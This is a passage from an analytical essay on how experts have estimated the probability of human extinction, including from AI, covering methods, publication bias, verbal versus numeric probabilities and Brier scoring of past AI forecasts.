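| Extrapolation and simple models | Asteroid impacts; the nearest match for trends in computing | Low | Low | High | Low |
| Individual opinion | Leslie's 5%, Bostrom, Rees | Low to medium | Very low | High | Low |
| Opinion surveys | Michie's poll, the Oxford survey, AI Impacts | Medium | Low | Medium | Low |
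| Weighted opinion, including superforecasters | Part of the 2022 tournament | Low to medium | Low | Low | Low |
| Structured discussion between experts | Delphi studies; part of the 2022 tournament | Medium to high | Medium | Low | Medium |

The early authors mostly used the methods rated lowest for rigour, which are also the easiest to use. A philosopher can apply the doomsday argument at a desk, while a Delphi study needs organisers, a panel and several rounds of questions. In a reply introduced by the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's *Quantifying the Probability of Existential Catastrophe*, Seth Baum held that researchers have to trade rigour against accessibility. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *Existential Risk Assessment*, accepted this but argued that the field could easily improve both.

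Leslie's case suggests how. Beard and colleagues discuss three ways of making an individual judgement more careful, which they take from a 2013 review of methods by Bruce Tonn and Dorian Stiefel:

- The assessor can divide the risk into separate threats and give each a probability, which Leslie did not do.
- The assessor can state how far each piece of evidence supports survival or extinction, and leave the rest of the probability unassigned. Evidence that humans adapt well might give 30 percent to survival over a thousand years and 10 percent to extinction, with 60 percent left open. A formula then combines the pieces.
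- The assessor can imagine as many routes to extinction as possible and judge what proportion of all possible futures they make up.

Any of these would let a reader dispute a single step instead of the whole answer. They require little more than writing down one's reasoning, yet Beard and colleagues found no estimate of existential risk that had used one of them well. Beard and colleagues suggest that authors avoid setting out their reasoning in full to protect their reputations, since doing so makes it easier to fault.

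Tonn and Stiefel judged methods by nine criteria, including the effort involved, transparency, credibility with policymakers and accuracy in other fields. Rowe and Beard (2018) report in *Probabilities, methodologies and the evidence base in existential risk assessments* that Tonn and Stiefel found strengths and weaknesses in every method and did not rank them overall. Tonn and Stiefel recommended using all the methods and giving the results to a panel of experts, who would make overall judgements. Rowe and Beard object that this mixes results meant for different purposes. The final figure would also still rest on the kind of holistic judgement that Leslie and Rees had made, though with better information.

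The ratings are themselves opinions. Rowe and Beard rated individual opinion "high" for its ability to handle uncertainty in 2018, but with Fox in 2020 they rated it "very low", having changed the criterion. The 2018 rating was based on whether a method can produce any useful answer when little is known, which a guess always does, and the 2020 rating on whether the method measures uncertainty.

A better-rated method does not guarantee agreement either. Beard and colleagues describe two estimates of the risk that research on modified flu viruses causes a pandemic. Both came from the same simple model, which multiplies the chance of a laboratory infection by the chance that it spreads, but they differed by a factor of more than ten million. The AI experts and superforecasters in the 2022 tournament differed by a factor of only eight.

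For AI, Beard and colleagues recommended replacing loose surveys with structured methods. The 2022 tournament used such methods to estimate extinction risk. In late 2025 another panel rated AI risks by the Delphi method over three rounds, according to IDM's *AI Risks Could Turn Catastrophic by 2030, Experts Warn*. These exercises are much more careful than anything from before 2005, but they still rely on people's opinions about an event without precedent.

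### Who publishes an estimate

People who published early figures may have been unusually worried. In 2009, Bostrom listed Leslie, Rees, Posner and himself, and wrote that "a publication bias" might explain such alarming opinions, because people who think the threats are severe are more likely to write books about them.

An invented example shows how strong this effect could be. Suppose that 900 of 1,000 scholars put the risk at 1 percent and the other 100 put it at 30 percent. If one in 1,000 of the first group and one in 20 of the second write a book about the risk, the second group will write about five or six books for every one by the first. The average estimate in the books will be about 26 percent, although the average among all the scholars is 3.9 percent.

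There is some evidence of such an effect in predictions of when AI will arrive. Grace compared Michie's 1972 poll with a collection of AI predictions, mostly public statements by individuals, and noted that publicly stated dates tend to be earlier. Michie's sixty-odd respondents, who included people who would never have published a prediction, gave later dates than the enthusiasts did. If publishing selects for early dates, it could also select for bold estimates of extinction risk.

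However, some experts avoid discussing extreme risks publicly or give deliberately low estimates. Beard and colleagues recount that the researcher David Manheim asked infectious disease specialists about a natural epidemic that kills a billion people. They were unwilling to be quoted because even discussing such an event might harm their reputations. Martin Hellman, an engineer who estimated the risk of nuclear war, deliberately kept his figure low to avoid seeming alarmist. If people generally hold back like this, anonymous surveys should produce higher figures than signed statements do. A commenter on *Existential risk from AI survey results* did not find this pattern in the data, since three earlier anonymous surveys had given notably lower estimates than the survey reported there.

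The later surveys are the best check on publication bias, because their organisers sought out people who had not volunteered an opinion. Their medians for AI are mostly 5 percent or less, well below the figures in the early books, though most of the early figures cover all dangers, not only AI. However, Sandle reported in November 2026 that unease about the pace of AI is no longer confined to a small group of safety campaigners. Publication bias probably made the early authors look more representative than they were, but it does not show that they were wrong.

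Bostrom was unsettled that the people who had studied the subject seemed to agree the risk was serious. Agreement among people who chose the subject because it worried them is weaker evidence than he implied. Differences between people's estimates may also partly reflect a general tendency towards pessimism or optimism. The Forecasting Research Institute reported that participants in the 2022 tournament who gave higher estimates for AI also tended to give higher ones for biological risks and nuclear weapons, though these subjects share little technical knowledge. Such a tendency would affect an all-causes figure most.

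The people who made these estimates also read and quoted one another, so their figures are not fully independent. Rowe and Beard think Rees's statements strongly influenced the economist Nicholas Stern, whose 2006 review of climate change for the British government used an extinction risk of 0.1 percent a year to decide how much less to value benefits in the distant future. They think he chose that figure to set the highest discount rate he considered justified. The figure in BioEdge is also 0.1 percent a year, credited to "scientists". All three could reflect Rees's opinion, though a reader might count them as separate sources.

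Figures also change as people repeat them, as Leslie's and Kurzweil's did in Joy's essay. Even Beard and colleagues, who write about the careless use of such numbers, list Rees's odds for the survival of civilisation as an estimate of human extinction. IDM gives the 2022 tournament's estimate for extinction by AI as "near 3 per cent", but that was the median for the AI experts only.

None of the early authors had a track record of forecasting questions like this, and nobody has acquired one since. In other fields, researchers can test experts on questions with known answers and give more weight to those who do well, but no such questions exist for extinction. Superforecasters have a track record, but it covers events within about a year, and Beard and colleagues note that their advantage shrinks considerably when they forecast further ahead. The lack of a relevant track record therefore counts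 against the later figures almost as much as the early ones. The authors could still have learned to judge their own uncertainty better, since a few hours of training makes most people reasonably good at it, but few people who publish estimates of existential risk mention having done so.

### A rough number or a word

Posner avoided these objections by calling the risk "significant", but a word like this can obscure how far apart estimates are. Leslie, for example, described a 60 percent chance of survival as "little more than a half chance" in his February 1996 article, then called 70 percent "encouragingly high" in his book a month later. Without the percentages, a reader would think he had changed his mind completely. In 1999 he wrote that humanity might have "a good chance", which could describe either figure.

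The 70 percent figure was also more reassuring than the rest of the book. Bracewell, who reviewed the book for Times Higher Education, was relieved to reach the figure after a series of alarming assessments.

The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change gives fixed meanings to words for probability. On its scale, "unlikely" means a probability of 0 to 33 percent, "very unlikely" 0 to 10 percent and "exceptionally unlikely" 0 to 1 percent. Leslie's 30 percent would count as unlikely, the AI experts' 3 percent as very unlikely and the superforecasters' 0.38 percent as exceptionally unlikely. These labels are clear, but all three sound reassuring, and a 30 percent risk of extinction is plainly a reason to worry.

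Numerical estimates can also be compared with a standard. IDM reports that many risk management frameworks treat a 10 percent chance of catastrophe over five years as intolerable. Calling the risk "significant" does not show whether the speaker thinks it exceeds that threshold, as a figure of 1 percent or 20 percent would.

The case against giving numbers is that readers trust them too much. Rowe and Beard warn that a mistaken or overconfident figure can lead to worse decisions than no figure, and they distinguish three uses that need different degrees of accuracy. Calculating the benefits of preventing a disaster requires a good estimate of its probability. Deciding which danger to tackle first requires only a ranking, and getting people to agree that a danger deserves attention may require only a rough lower limit. Bostrom's minimum of 25 percent suits this last purpose, but using it in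 a calculation causes problems.

Authors could give a range, but policymakers and journalists often reduce it to its middle or one end. The climate panel also states confidence separately from probability. Leslie could easily have written "30 percent, low confidence", which is close to what he meant by "guesstimate". A median on its own conceals both each expert's own uncertainty and the disagreement between experts, but later work can measure the two separately. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025), which covers many forecasts about AI, each accounted for roughly half of the total variation.

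### What can be checked now

Forecasters usually grade probabilities with the Brier score, the squared difference between the forecast and the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A perfect forecast scores 0, the worst possible forecast scores 1, and a forecast of 50 percent scores 0.25 whatever happens.

The score can't usefully test forecasts of extinction, because only survivors could calculate it. If humanity reaches 2100, the superforecasters' 0.38 percent will score 0.00001 and the AI experts' 3 percent will score 0.0009, and a forecast of zero will do better than either. The ranking would be the same if the true risk had been 40 percent and humanity had been lucky. The highest estimate would score best only if humanity died out.

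Thirty years without extinction are only weak evidence for Leslie's 5 percent estimate over his 40 percent estimate. At a constant rate of risk, the 40 percent estimate implied a 97 percent chance of surviving from 1996 to 2026, and the 5 percent estimate implied a 99.7 percent chance, which gives a likelihood ratio of 1.03.

Researchers have looked for substitutes for scoring extinction forecasts against the outcome. Toby Ord suggested betting on near misses, such as an asteroid that passes closer than the Moon or a nuclear explosion caused by terrorists, because people would still be alive to collect. *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, a proposal for eliciting better estimates, treats choosing the scoring rules as a separate task. The 2022 tournament scored people on how well they predicted one another's answers, which may reward only knowledge of others' opinions.

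Forecasts of what machines will be able to do are much easier to check, and the dates given in many of the early ones have passed. Good thought an ultraintelligent machine more likely than not by 2000, and he was wrong. The respondents to Michie's 1972 poll did better than the field's reputation suggests. When Grace looked at their answers in January 2015, only those of twenty years or less had proved wrong, and almost three quarters could still come true. Respondents to surveys from around that time still gave at least a 10 percent chance of human-level AI by 2022, the median date in Michie's poll. But 2022 passed without it, so about 59 percent of the answers have now proved too early. The rest, which were for more than fifty years, may still be right.

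There is little evidence on early forecasts. Grace knew of only eleven other predictions from before 1980 in the collection she used, so one poll counts for more than all the rest. That poll still suggests that the extreme optimism of the 1950s had faded within about fifteen years.

Some recent forecasts have instead underestimated AI progress. In the 2022 tournament, superforecasters gave AI a 2.3 percent chance of a gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad, and experts gave it 8.6 percent. AI achieved that result, so their Brier scores are 0.95 and 0.84, both far worse than a 50 percent forecast would have scored. In 2025, Murphy and colleagues reported that the median expert gave a 60 percent chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, a Millennium Prize Problem by 2040. These are seven famous mathematics problems, each with a million-dollar prize. The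 forecast will score 0.16 if this happens by 2040, however early, and 0.36 if it does not. At a constant rate, though, a 60 percent chance over fifteen years is only about 6 percent for the first year.

Forecasters can now also be graded on shorter-term questions. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* describes a 2026 round that asked about near-term progress on the research group METR's benchmark of how long a task AI can complete. The next round asked whether the United States, Britain or the European Union would restrict the first public release of an AI system on safety grounds by 2030, and the median forecast was a 50 percent chance. Days after that round closed, the American government suspended foreigners' access to two of Anthropic's models. The Forecasting Research Institute did not count this because the models were already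 public. Much of the work of forecasting is writing questions precisely enough to settle such cases, and Michie's question about "ultimate" takeover could never have been settled.

A good record of forecasting machines' abilities would be only indirect evidence that someone can forecast extinction. Beard and colleagues see no obvious way to tell how success on short-range questions relates to success on long-range ones. An extinction estimate also depends on a judgement about what very capable machines would do to people, and none of the questions that have come due so far has tested that judgement.
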